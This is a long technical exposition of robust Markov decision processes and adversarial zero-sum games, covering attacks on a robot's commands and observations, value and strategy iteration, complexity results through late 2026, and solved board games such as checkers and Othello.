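Researchers who study robust Markov decision processes call a set of possible transition probabilities *(s, a)-rectangular* if nature can choose them separately for each state and action, a condition that budgets violate. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, credit Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) with dynamic-programming methods for such sets, and note that the model includes turn-based zero-sum games as a special case.

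Action attacks with a separate feasible set B(s, a) for each command fit this definition, but attacks limited by a budget don't, because a change at Start may rule out a change at Road. Adding d to the state fixes this, because what the attacker can do at (s, d) after command a no longer depends on what happened earlier. The same fix works for any limit that can be summarised in a short record of the past, provided the victim can see that record.

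Rectangular sets make the calculation easy, but Wu and colleagues point out that these sets allow the worst case to occur everywhere at once. In the delivery game, the defender loses 0.9 through this excess caution if the attacker can make only one change.

### Changes that depend on the last change

An attack at one stage can also limit the attack at the next. If the attacker is pushing a robot to the left, its equipment may need time before it can push equally hard to the right. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) puts two limits on such an attacker. Each push p may have size at most ε, and two successive pushes may differ by at most ε̄. The second limit has no effect if ε̄ is at least 2ε, since two allowed pushes cannot differ by more than 2ε.

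In a small game, designers can add the previous push to the state. With five possible pushes, a site of 100 cells would have 500 states at each stage. But real forces vary continuously, and the victim may not see them. Liang and colleagues therefore train the victim and the attacker against each other instead of filling in a table. Each side keeps a growing collection of policies and learns new replies to a mixture of the other side's policies. They tested the method on five simulated robots that hop, walk or run. When the attacker falsified observations under the coupling limit, their agents scored 45 per cent more on average than the strongest earlier method.

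One of their results also shows a weakness of tests with trained attackers. When Liang and colleagues relaxed the coupling limit, attacks did less harm to agents trained by an earlier method. An optimal attacker would do at least as much harm with more options, because it could ignore the new ones. The less restricted attackers had probably failed to find the best attack in a larger search space. Tests against them therefore made the earlier agents look safer than they were.

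### Solving a small game at every state

In the game of matching pennies, each side picks heads or tails, and the victim gets 1 if the picks match and 0 if they differ. As with the two roads, the order of moves matters. The victim gets 0 if it shows its pick first and 1 if it sees the attacker's pick before choosing. If they pick at the same time, either side can fix the victim's average payoff at 0.5 by tossing a coin.

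Rollback needs one new step for games of this kind. At each state, the designers write down a table with a row for each command a and a column for each attacker's move b, and fill it with

qₕ(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) · Vₕ₊₁(s′).

The value of the state is the value of this table as a one-stage game:

Vₕ(s) = max over p of min over b of Σ p(a) · qₕ(s, a, b),

where p(a) is the probability with which the victim sends a. Linear programming finds the best probabilities. Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, use this recursion with an extra minimum for uncertain transitions. The framework is much older: Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, credit it to Shapley's work of 1953 and a 1994 paper by Littman.

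Suppose a robot picks the north or south road while the attacker blocks one of them. If it picks the blocked road, the game ends with 0. An open south road earns 2 and ends the game. An open north road leads to a yard with two doors, where the attacker locks one door as the robot picks, and an open door earns 8. The yard is a game of matching pennies for 8 points, so it is worth 4. Rollback puts that value into the table for the start:

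| | Attacker blocks north | Attacker blocks south |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes north road | 0 | 4 |
| Robot takes south road | 2 | 0 |

The robot should take the north road with probability 1/3, which gives it 4/3 on average whichever road the attacker blocks. It uses the more valuable road less often because the attacker blocks that road two times in three. The game would be worth 0 if the robot had to reveal its choice at every stage, and 2 if it could see the attacker's choice each time.

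The earlier induction proof still works with these probabilities in place of a single command. The victim's random choice guarantees at least Vₕ(s) against every b, and by the minimax theorem the attacker has a random choice that keeps the victim from getting more than Vₕ(s). But the victim has to keep each draw secret until both sides have moved, because an attacker that can predict the random number generator effectively moves second.

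Designers may also have reasons to avoid random policies. Wu and colleagues mention that hospitals could face legal trouble for choosing treatments at random, and that pedestrians would find it hard to predict a car that acts at random. In the yard, however, a robot with a fixed rule gets nothing once the attacker knows it.

Robust Markov decision processes have a similar case, called *s-rectangular* uncertainty. Nature chooses separately for each state, but it must set the transition probabilities for all the actions there before it sees which one the victim draws. According to Wu and colleagues, Wiesemann and co-authors showed that randomising can improve the victim's guarantee under this kind of uncertainty, and that a form of value iteration finds the best randomised policy in polynomial time.

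Zhou and Wei point out that the game can stop being zero-sum when the transitions are also uncertain. Their recursion assumes that both sides plan for the transitions that are worst for the victim. If the attacker instead plans for those that are worst for itself, the two sides value the same outcome differently. For example, if an outcome may give the victim a reward of either 0 or 1, a cautious victim plans for 0 and a cautious attacker plans for 1. The recursion then no longer describes how both sides would play, but the victim can still use it to compute the reward it can guarantee itself.

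### Why false observations break the method

In one example, a victim acts once, in state x or state y. The reward for action a is 1 in x and 0 in y, and the reward for action b is 0 in x and 1 in y. The attacker knows the true state and chooses which of the two states the victim sees.

| Policy | Reward if the state is x | Reward if the state is y |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the display | 0 | 0 |
| Always a | 1 | 0 |
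| Always b | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No policy is best from both states. Let p be the probability that the victim plays action a when it sees x, and q the probability that it plays action a when it sees y. In state x, the attacker shows whichever state makes action a less likely, so the victim gets min(p, q). In state y, the attacker shows whichever state makes action a more likely, so the victim gets 1 − max(p, q). The two rewards add up to 1 − |p − q|, which is at most 1. The victim can therefore get a higher guarantee in one state only by accepting a lower one in the other, and it gains nothing by reacting to the display.

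Ordinary rollback can choose the action for x without affecting y. Here, the entry for "the display shows x" determines what the victim does in both states, so the designers cannot solve them separately. The best policy also depends on how likely each state is. If x occurs with probability 0.7, "always a" gives the best guarantee, an average of 0.7. If the designers don't know the probability, tossing a coin guarantees an average of 0.5.

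Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) study this problem over many stages in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In their model, a state-adversarial Markov decision process, the attacker can show the victim any state from a set B(s) when the true state is s. For policies that respond only to the current observation, they prove that a randomised policy can beat every deterministic one and that there may be no policy that is best at every state.

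Their example has three states in a ring and two actions, "stay" and "move". The victim earns 1 for moving out of the first state or for staying in either of the others. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker can show any state. (The paper's appendix lists some of the transitions differently, but its values fit this version.)

| Policy | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
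| Best policy without an attack, not attacked | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The last three policies ignore the display, so the attack cannot affect them. A victim that stays with probability 0.8 whatever it sees gets about 59, 61 and 60. This is better than the coin from every state, but from the second and third states it is still well below the 100 that "always stay" would earn.

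Zhang and colleagues also prove that a victim loses little if it behaves almost identically in states that the attacker can make look alike. The loss is at most the largest difference between the action probabilities in such states, multiplied by 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] and by the largest possible reward. For γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, that is 19,802 times the difference. Since the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, this limit is informative only if the difference is below about 0.005. The theorem is a reason to train policies that respond smoothly to what they observe, but the limit is rarely small enough to be useful.

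### Why the problem is hard to compute

McMahan and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately optimal defence against false observations is NP-hard. They start from a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker has incomplete information about the state and no opponent. Finding good policies for POMDPs was already known to be NP-hard.

The proof turns any POMDP into a defence problem. It only needs to cover POMDPs in which each state s always produces the same observation o(s), because any other POMDP can be rewritten in this form without growing too much. McMahan and colleagues restrict the attacker to the feasible set B(s) = {o(s)}. For example, if cells 3 and 7 of a corridor look identical, the attacker has to show "cell 3" in both. Since the attacker has no choices, the best defence is the best policy for the original POMDP.

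The attacker in this proof only reproduces the camera's ordinary limits. The problem is therefore hard even when nobody tries to mislead the victim, because the victim doesn't know where it is. The proof covers policies that use only the current observation. McMahan and colleagues note that the best defence generally depends on the whole history of observations, since earlier ones can help the victim work out where it is now.

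### Tracking what the state might be

In an ordinary POMDP, the decision-maker can replace the history with a *belief*, which gives the probability of each state. After action a and observation o, the new belief in s′ is proportional to

O(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (old belief in s).

Rollback can then work on beliefs instead of states. Under attack, though, the observation probabilities O depend on the attacker's policy, as *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) explains. Suppose x and y are equally likely and the victim thinks the attacker lies one time in five. When the display shows x, the victim assigns x a probability of 0.8 and plays a. If the attacker in fact always lies, the victim gets 0.

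Sun and Zheng (2024) avoid this in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* by keeping a set of possible states without probabilities, as the cautious agents of Venkatesh and colleagues did. After each action, the victim lists every state it could have reached, then removes those the attacker could not have disguised as the new observation.

For example, a robot moves forward one cell at a time along a corridor, and the attacker can falsify its reported position by at most one cell. The first report is 4, so the robot is in cell 3, 4 or 5. After it moves, it must be in 4, 5 or 6, and a second report of 4 rules out 6. After another move it is in 5 or 6, and a report of 7 leaves only 6. The attacker revealed the position by varying the error between reports. If it had added one to the true position every time, three cells would still be possible. Sun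 and Zheng leave open how to build a strong attacker that exploits or manipulates the victim's belief.

The true state is always in the set if the designers have the right feasible set and transition model. But choosing the action with the best worst case over the set can be too cautious, because each action may be worst in a different state. When the set is {x, y}, both actions have a worst case of 0, although choosing between them by coin toss would guarantee 0.5. In large or continuous state spaces, even computing the set becomes infeasible. Sun and Zheng approximate it with a neural network trained on random actions and random attacks, so the approximate set is not guaranteed to contain the true state when a deliberate attacker chooses the observations.

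### Rollback on beliefs

An exact solution has to find the attacker's policy and the victim's beliefs together. This is easier if the attacker sees everything and only the victim lacks information. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) describes the value of such a game as a function of the victim's belief. In the game with x and y, if β is the probability of x, the value is the larger of β and 1 − β. The victim can guarantee this value by ignoring the display, and the attacker can prevent it from getting more by always showing the same state. In longer games, the attacker also has to consider what its actions reveal, because they change the victim's belief.

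*Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) uses linear programming to compute the value of a game with t stages from the values of games with t − 1 stages. This is still rollback, but over beliefs instead of states. Even a game with two states has infinitely many beliefs, so the designers cannot store a separate value for each one. They can store straight-line pieces instead, such as β and 1 − β in the example, but longer games may need very many pieces.

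If both sides have private information, each needs beliefs about what the other may have seen as well as about the state. Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022), in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, presented a search method for these games that provably gets within any chosen margin of the optimum in finite time. Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, object that earlier conversions of these games rely on an imaginary planner who chooses for both sides using information that neither has. In their version, each side tracks every probability distribution over hidden states and histories that is consistent with its own past rules for choosing actions. They prove that this preserves the values and equilibria of the original game, and their solver matched or beat existing methods on standard test problems.

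The method still requires a lot of computation, because a rule for one stage has to give an action for every history the player might have seen. With only two actions and two private observations at each stage, there are 4ᵗ such histories after t stages, or more than a trillion after 20.

Protecting the observations may therefore be better than planning around false ones. If the robot has a position sensor that identifies the true state and that the attacker cannot falsify, ordinary rollback works again. In the game with x and y, when both states are equally likely, such a sensor raises the victim's guarantee from 0.5 to 1, so it is worth buying if it costs less than 0.5 payoff units per game.

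## When can the computation be done in reasonable time?

When the victim sees the true state and the game has a fixed number of stages, rollback takes little computation, and a laptop would solve the grid experiment almost instantly. Games without a last stage need other methods. Their running time depends on how strongly the designers discount the future and on whether the attacker wants anything besides the victim's loss.

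### Counting the work for a fixed number of stages

Rollback compares every command with every reply, in every state and at every stage. The number of comparisons is therefore at most

stages × states × commands × replies.

For a game with 20 stages, 100 cells, five commands and up to five replies to each command, backward induction needs at most 50,000 comparisons. Each comparison requires averaging over the possible next states, of which there are about two for a robot on slippery ground. Testing every policy would require checking 5²⁰⁰⁰ policies, a number with 1,398 digits.

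Reusing values reduces the work further. The number qₕ(s, b) depends on the command that takes effect, not the one the robot sent, so a program can compute 10,000 such numbers and look them up 50,000 times. State attacks add at most 100 × 100 comparisons per stage, or 200,000 in all, because the worst cell to which the attacker can move a robot arriving in s′ does not depend on how the robot got there.

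The computation time grows in proportion to each factor, but a factor can be enormous. McMahan and colleagues point out that their results also hold for a team of victims if the designers treat the team as a single victim whose action lists one command per member. Five robots with five commands each have 3,125 joint commands. If the attacker can replace any of these with any other, there are almost ten million pairs to compare in each state. Five robots on 100 cells have ten billion joint states.

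Against a zero-sum attacker, the program needs only one table and does not have to track sets of best responses or break ties. With a fixed horizon, this saves only about half the work. It saves much more when the game has no last stage. It also saves much more when the victim can commit to threats, because finding the best commitment against an attacker with its own aims is NP-hard.

### Value iteration for endless games with a discount

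In an endless game there is no final stage from which to start. With a discount factor γ below 1, the designers can begin with a guess instead. They write any number next to each state, treat these numbers as continuation values, and carry out one round of rollback:

new V(s) = max over a of min over b in B(s, a) of [ r(s, b) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, b) · V(s′) ].

They then feed the new table into the same formula and repeat. This is *value iteration*, and it works because each round shrinks the error. If two tables differ by at most D in any state, their averages over next states also differ by at most D, and multiplying by γ reduces this to γD. Taking a minimum or a maximum cannot increase this difference, so the two new tables differ by at most γD.

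Such an update is called a *contraction*. Only one table can stay unchanged under it, because two unchanged tables at distance D would satisfy D ≤ γD, so D must be zero. That table contains the minimax values, and repeating the update from any starting guess converges to it.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. An initial table of zeros is wrong by at most 100, and after k rounds the error is at most 100 × 0.99ᵏ, which falls below 0.01 after 917 rounds. On the grid each round takes 2,500 comparisons, so the whole calculation takes about 2.3 million comparisons. The policy needs only 100 entries instead of 2,000, because the robot's best action doesn't depend on the time when there is no deadline.

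A policy can be less accurate than the table it is based on. In general, if the table has error ε, the policy can lose up to 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 1.98 here. Starting the table from zero avoids this problem when rewards are never negative. The entries then never fall from one round to the next, and a robot that follows the commands chosen in the last round is guaranteed at least the table's value from every state.

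The number of rounds depends heavily on the discount factor. For an error of 0.01, value iteration needs 11,508 rounds at γ = 0.999 and 138,149 at γ = 0.9999. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, note that the standard bound grows with 1/(1 − γ), so it can be exponential in the length of the input. Each extra 9 at the end of γ adds only one digit to the input but multiplies 1/(1 − γ) by ten.

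### Strategy iteration

Value iteration approaches the answer without having to reach it. *Strategy iteration*, also called policy iteration, finds it exactly:

1. Start with any policy for the victim.
2. Solve the attacker's planning problem against that policy, which gives the amount the policy guarantees from each state.
3. In each state, treat these guarantees as continuation values and switch to the command with the best worst case, keeping the old one if nothing beats it.
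4. If no command has changed, stop. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Consider a robot that moves between a shed and a field, with γ = 0.9.

| State | Command | Result if the attacker leaves it alone | Result if the attacker changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shed | wait | Earns 1, stays in the shed | No change possible |
| Shed | go | Earns 0, moves to the field | No change possible |
| Field | gather | Earns 3, stays in the field | Earns 0, returns to the shed |
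| Field | guard | Earns 2, stays in the field | No change possible |

Suppose the robot starts with "wait" and "gather".

| Round | Policy | Guarantee from the shed | Guarantee from the field | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wait, gather | 10 | 9 | "Guard" replaces "gather" |
| 2 | wait, guard | 10 | 20 | "Go" replaces "wait" |
| 3 | go, guard | 18 | 20 | None |

In the first round, the attacker sends the gathering robot back to the shed, where it waits forever, so the field is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Guarding for one stage would raise this to 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1. Once the robot guards, the field is worth 20, and leaving the shed becomes worthwhile. Value iteration starting from zero picks the same two commands from its third round on, but takes 73 rounds to bring the values within 0.01 of the exact ones.

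Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Linear Equations with Min and Max Operators*, explain that the method stops because each round improves the policy, so no policy can come up twice. That argument alone gives only a loose limit on the running time, because a robot that can choose among five commands in each of 100 cells has about 10⁷⁰ policies. They add that both methods do very well in practice.

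A much better limit exists for a fixed discount factor. As Asadi and colleagues recount, Ye proved in 2011 that a single decision-maker's problem has a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, and Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick extended the result to turn-based games in 2013. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic operations depends on how many states and actions there are but not on the size of the rewards or the precision of the probabilities. A lava penalty of 20 million adds nothing to the bound that a penalty of 20 doesn't. For n states and m actions in total, strategy iteration needs at most on the order of

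m/(1 − γ) · log( n/(1 − γ) )

rounds. The proof shows that every batch of about 1/(1 − γ) · log(n/(1 − γ)) rounds eliminates at least one action for good, and there are only m actions to eliminate.

McMahan and colleagues state that the victim can compute an optimal stationary defence, one that does not depend on the time step, in polynomial time if the attacker is fully adversarial and cannot falsify observations. Strategy iteration justifies this claim only when the discount factor is fixed in advance. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, still reported no known polynomial-time method for the case where the discount factor is part of the input and may be arbitrarily close to 1.

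### Uncertain probabilities

In 2026, Asadi and colleagues extended the strongly polynomial bound to robust Markov decision processes in which each transition probability may differ from its estimate by up to a given margin. The uncertainty is (s, a)-rectangular, and the discount factor is again fixed.

The 2013 theorem does not already cover this case, because the known conversion into a turn-based game, with nature as the attacker, gives the attacker one move for each corner of the set of possible probabilities. If an action has 20 equally likely outcomes and every probability may shift by the same small amount, the set has 184,756 corners. An earlier paper claimed a polynomial bound from the 2013 theorem, and Asadi and colleagues call that claim an oversight.

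Their algorithm finds nature's choice without listing the corners, by sorting the possible next states by value and moving as much probability as the margins allow from the best to the worst. For example, suppose three next states are worth 10, 5 and 0 to the victim, with estimated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each probability may be off by 0.1. Nature moves 0.1 from the first state to the last, and the victim's expected value falls from 6.5 to 5.5. Sorting 20 outcomes takes almost no time. The hard part of the proof was showing that strategy iteration still stops after a polynomial number of rounds when nature has a continuous range of choices.

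### Endless games without a discount

Some owners have no reason to discount. If an owner cares only whether the robot ever reaches the bay, the problem is a *simple stochastic game*, where the value is the probability of reaching a target. If the owner cares about deliveries per day over the long run, it is a *mean-payoff game*, where the value is the average reward per stage.

Value iteration can be very slow. Suppose a robot must make 20 successful moves in a row to get through a corridor, each move succeeds with probability 1/2, and any failure sends it back to the start. The robot will eventually get through, so the true value is 1. If value iteration starts from zero, its estimate after k rounds is the probability of getting through within k moves. The crossing takes about two million moves on average, and value iteration needs nearly ten million rounds to come within 0.01 of the true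 value. Strategy iteration avoids this delay because it solves the equations for a fixed policy directly.

Approximating an undiscounted game with a discount factor very close to 1 is not a general solution. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) cites a result by Boros and co-authors showing that, even with one player and a single random position, the discount factor may have to be exponentially close to 1, which makes the bound for strategy iteration exponential.

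Deciding whether the victim can guarantee at least some amount t in these games is very unlikely to be NP-hard, yet for decades nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for it, even for games without chance events. If the answer is yes, a good policy for the victim proves it, because anyone can solve the attacker's planning problem against that policy in polynomial time. If the answer is no, a good policy for the attacker proves it in the same way. The problem is therefore in both NP, the class of problems with short proofs for "yes", and coNP, the class with short proofs for "no". If a problem in both classes were NP-hard, the two classes would be equal.

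In a discounted game, anyone who knows the value of every state can find the best policy in linear time. But Dorfman and Zwick proved in October 2026 that in a mean-payoff game without chance events, finding the best policies from the values is as hard as solving the game from scratch, up to polynomial factors. This holds even if the other side's optimal policy is also known.

Knowing the best long-run average reward from each state may not be enough to identify a good policy. Suppose a robot can work, which earns 1, or stroll, which earns 0, and both leave it where it is. The best long-run average is 1, and one stroll doesn't reduce it, so both commands lead to a state with the same value. But a robot that always strolls earns nothing. Discounting distinguishes the two commands, since at γ = 0.99 working now is worth 100 and strolling now is worth 99. In the undiscounted game, the designers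 need a second number for each state, called its bias, which records the gains and losses that the long-run average leaves out.

### The results of October and November 2026

What is known about these games changed within a few weeks. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to some of the internal-model proofs that OpenAI released in October, lists quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. (In a parity game, the winner depends on which priorities keep recurring.) Lu and colleagues report that the algorithm for stochastic mean-payoff games takes 2 to the power O((log L)²) steps, where L is the length of the input. It covers turn-based games with whole-number rewards and rational probabilities, and finds the states from which the maximising player can guarantee an average reward of at least zero. Subtracting t from every reward tests for an average of at least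 t instead, so designers can narrow down the exact value by repeating the test with different values of t.

Quasipolynomial growth is slower than exponential but faster than any polynomial. For an input of length L = 1,000, ignoring constants, the quasipolynomial bound is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10⁹ for a cubic algorithm and 10³⁰¹ for one that takes 2ᴸ steps.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42 per cent of the results in OpenAI's release have a complete proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. They also counted three withdrawn proofs. The quasipolynomial bound for stochastic games has separate support, because Soleymani and Farina reached such a bound at the same time by a different method.

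Their algorithm works on any contraction, whether or not it comes from a game. It keeps a range for the value of each state. In each round, it finds which end of each range it can safely move inward by an eighth of the range's width, then moves that end. After 69 rounds, each range has shrunk to a ten-thousandth of its original width, whatever the discount factor. Value iteration needs 917 rounds for the same relative accuracy at γ = 0.99, and far more as γ approaches 1. However, each round of their algorithm takes much more computation, because choosing which end to move requires solving many smaller problems of the same kind, each with at most half as many states.

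The method solves simple stochastic games exactly. Andersson and Miltersen showed that a polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic, discounted or stochastic mean-payoff games would yield polynomial-time algorithms for the other two. The same conversions preserve a quasipolynomial bound, so the method also applies to a zero-sum attack game with any discount factor, even one given as part of the input. Soleymani and Farina's algorithm also approximates the values of games where both sides move at once.

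In November, Lu and colleagues gave a strongly polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games with a fixed number k of random positions. For a game of size N, it takes N to the power O(2ᵏ) operations, so each extra random position roughly squares the work. With k = 0, it solves games without chance events in polynomial time, so Dorfman and Zwick's equivalence no longer marks a barrier. In the robot's game, a random position is a pair of a cell and a command whose result is uncertain. The algorithm removes these positions one at a time, replacing each with an endpoint of unknown value x. It then searches for the x that equals the average value of the position's real successors, and discounting ensures that exactly one x does.

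One lemma in their proof is more general than the main theorem. It gives an algorithm for finding approximate fixed points of any update that never widens the largest gap between two tables, in time polynomial in the number of states and the number of digits required. Soleymani and Farina had called essentially this problem a central open one and explained that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for simple stochastic games and for stochastic mean-payoff games. Together, the two papers appear to show that all the turn-based zero-sum games discussed here can be solved in polynomial time, however many random positions they contain. The main theorem is narrower because it meets a stricter requirement, that the number of operations not depend on the size of the rewards or the precision of the probabilities.

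These results do not yet give designers a faster program. The bound for the search procedure behind the lemma grows with the 60th power of the number of dimensions, and for 100 states that factor alone is 10¹²⁰. Value iteration and strategy iteration remain the sensible choices for a robot on a building site.

### Endless games against an attacker with its own aims

Contraction fails once the attacker has its own reward function. Suppose the attacker is almost indifferent between two replies, one that leaves the victim with 10 and one that leaves it with −20. A change of 0.001 in the attacker's continuation value can reverse its choice and change the victim's value by 30. Small errors in the attacker's value table can therefore cause large errors in the victim's, and repeated updates may not converge. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, because an attacker that is almost indifferent between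 two replies does almost the same harm with either.

Designers may still want an equilibrium in stationary policies. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford proved in 2022 that finding one is *PPAD-hard*, even in turn-based games with a discount. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. A polynomial-time method for a PPAD-hard problem would also find an equilibrium in any two-player game defined by a payoff table in polynomial time. In the same year, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved that a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which a shared random signal may coordinate the players, is also hard to find. Their result holds even when there are only two players, they take turns, and the designers accept a fixed margin of error. McMahan and colleagues cite this result to show how much easier the zero-sum case is.

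The hardness results depend on the policy being stationary. If the designers let the policy depend on the stage, they can cut the game off after 917 stages and use ordinary rollback with two tables. With γ = 0.99 and both sides' rewards between 0 and 1, all rewards after that point are together worth less than 0.01 at the start, so neither side can gain more than 0.01 by changing its policy before play begins. The victim's policy has 91,700 entries instead of 100, and the calculation takes a few million comparisons. The hardness results are therefore a reason to give up compact policies before giving up on the calculation. However, the approximation weakens as play nears the cut-off, and the result is only an equilibrium, which can be far worse for the victim than its best commitment.

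### Learning the game from samples

All these methods need the transition probabilities. Designers who don't know them may have a simulator that can start from any state, apply any command and report what happens. Sidford and co-authors showed in 2020 that, for a discounted turn-based zero-sum game, about

1 / ( (1 − γ)³ · ε² )

samples for each state and action are enough to find a policy within ε of the best, apart from logarithmic factors and with high probability. No method can do much better, because a single decision-maker without an opponent already needs that many. The opponent therefore adds almost nothing to the number of samples per pair.

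Cui and Yang proved in 2021 that the most obvious method, estimating each probability by its observed frequency and then solving the estimated game, achieves essentially the same rate. McMahan and colleagues rely on this result when they say that the victim can learn a stationary defence from a polynomial number of samples.

With γ = 0.99 and an error of 1 on a scale that runs to 100, the formula still gives a million samples for each pair of a cell and a command that takes effect. The grid has 500 such pairs, so the total is 500 million samples. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take a hundred times as many.

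A robot that learns on the site instead of in a simulator also needs a learning method that works without observing the other side's moves, because, as McMahan and colleagues note, the victim sees the effects of an attack but not the attack itself. The designers cannot determine from samples what belongs in the feasible set. A year of undisturbed deliveries gives good estimates of how often the robot slips on clay, but no evidence about what a transmitter could do to its commands.

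### Costs by setting

Except in the last row, the victim sees the true state. Except in the row on learning, the designers also know the probabilities.

| Setting | What the designers want | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon, zero-sum | Minimax policy | Stages × states × commands × replies; 50,000 comparisons on the grid |
| Fixed horizon, attacker with its own aims | Rollback policy | About twice as much |
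| Fixed horizon, attacker with its own aims | Best commitment | NP-hard |
| Endless, zero-sum, fixed discount factor | Minimax policy | Strongly polynomial by strategy iteration; 917 rounds of value iteration for an error of 0.01 at γ = 0.99 |
| Endless, zero-sum, no discount or any discount factor | Minimax policy | Quasipolynomial since October 2026; apparently polynomial since November 2026 |
| Endless, discounted, attacker with its own aims | Stationary equilibrium | PPAD-hard |
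| Endless, fixed discount factor, attacker with its own aims | Approximate equilibrium that depends on the stage | Polynomial, by cutting the game off and using rollback |
| Endless, discounted, zero-sum, unknown probabilities | Minimax policy within ε | About 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) simulator samples per state and action |
| False observations | Approximately optimal defence | NP-hard |

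## What remains of the guarantee when the table is too large to fill?

The table for the grid experiment has 2,000 entries, but checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many for any computer to store a value for each. In a game of that size, designers can skip positions that cannot affect the answer, which keeps the victim's guarantee from the starting position exact. They can also estimate the values, but the guarantee then falls by an amount that depends on the largest error anywhere in the game.

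### Alpha-beta pruning

A program can search forward from the current state instead of solving every state. It follows each command and reply to the end of the game, passing values back as it goes. *Alpha-beta pruning* shortens this search by dropping a command as soon as one reply leaves the victim with no more than another command already guarantees.

Suppose the robot has three commands, the attacker has three replies to each, and the game then ends. The program reads this table row by row, from left to right.

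| Command | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 5 | 8 | Guarantees 3 |
| Forward | 2 | 7 (skipped) | 9 (skipped) | At most 2 |
| Right | 4 | 1 | 6 (skipped) | At most 1 |

One reply to "forward" gives the robot 2, so the program can ignore the other two replies. It reads six of the nine outcomes and finds the same value as rollback, 3. It would have had to read all nine if it had worked from the bottom row up, so a good guess about which moves are best saves a lot of work. With b possible moves in every position and a game of d moves, there are b^d lines of play, but a search that always tries the best move first needs only about b^(d/2) of them. For eight possible moves in each position and a game of 20 moves, that is about a billion instead of a billion billion.

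Chance events make pruning harder. If a command has several possible results, the program can drop it early only if it has limits on the rewards from the results it has not yet examined. For example, if a command leads to a reward of 0 with probability 0.9 and no reward exceeds 10, the command is worth at most 1.

### Checkers and Othello

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, combined rollback with forward search to prove that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They worked backward to compute the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces. There are about 39 trillion of these, and the compressed results take up 237 gigabytes. They also searched forward from the opening, through roughly 10¹⁴ more positions, until they reached positions with known results. Together, the two parts cover about one in every 3.6 million positions in the game.

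In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) proved that Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions, is also a draw. Takizawa used an existing Othello program to estimate the results of nearly three million positions with 50 empty squares, then picked 2,587 whose predicted results, if correct, would together prove a draw. All 2,587 predictions were correct. Checking them required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in all, or one for every 6.5 billion in the game.

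Both projects relied heavily on estimates, but only to decide what to search. A bad estimate could waste computing time but could not make the proof wrong, because every value in the proof came from the end of a game.

### Best play after an opponent's mistake

These results are *weak* solutions, which give the value of the opening position and a policy that guarantees it. If an opponent blunders, the policy may draw from a position it could win. The robot that took 7 instead of 9 at Depot had the same fault. Pruning can therefore keep the guarantee from the start while losing subgame perfection.

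Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, proposes a compromise in which the program finds the best move in every position that can arise when one side follows its own policy and the other plays anything. Takizawa tested this on a smaller, 36-square Othello board.

| What the solution covers | Positions examined |
|---|---|
| The opening value and a policy that guarantees it | 1.3 billion |
| Best play after any mistakes by the opponent | 43 billion |
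| Every reachable position | More than 4.4 trillion before storage ran out |

The extra protection required about 32 times as many positions as the weak solution, but the finished table holds only 97 million entries because most of those positions are needed only to prove the entries correct. Such a table seems a good goal for a victim, which doesn't need entries for positions it could reach only by departing from its own policy. A robot that an operator may pick up and put down anywhere would still need the full table.

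Designers can sometimes fill even a huge table. Connect Four has about 4.5 trillion positions, and Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, worked backward through all of them in 47 hours on one processor core. The method describes large sets of positions with compact logical diagrams instead of handling positions one at a time. The table takes up 89.6 gigabytes, about 50 positions per byte. This works only if the game is regular enough for the diagrams to stay small.

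### How errors add up over the stages

If none of these exact methods is practical, designers can replace the table with a formula or a neural network that estimates continuation values. Let Uₕ(s) be the estimate for state s at stage h, set to zero after the last stage. Let Fₕ(s) be the value from one exact step of rollback that uses the next stage's estimates in place of the true values.

If Uₕ(s) differs from Fₕ(s) by at most e at every state and stage, then every estimate at the first stage is off by at most H·e.

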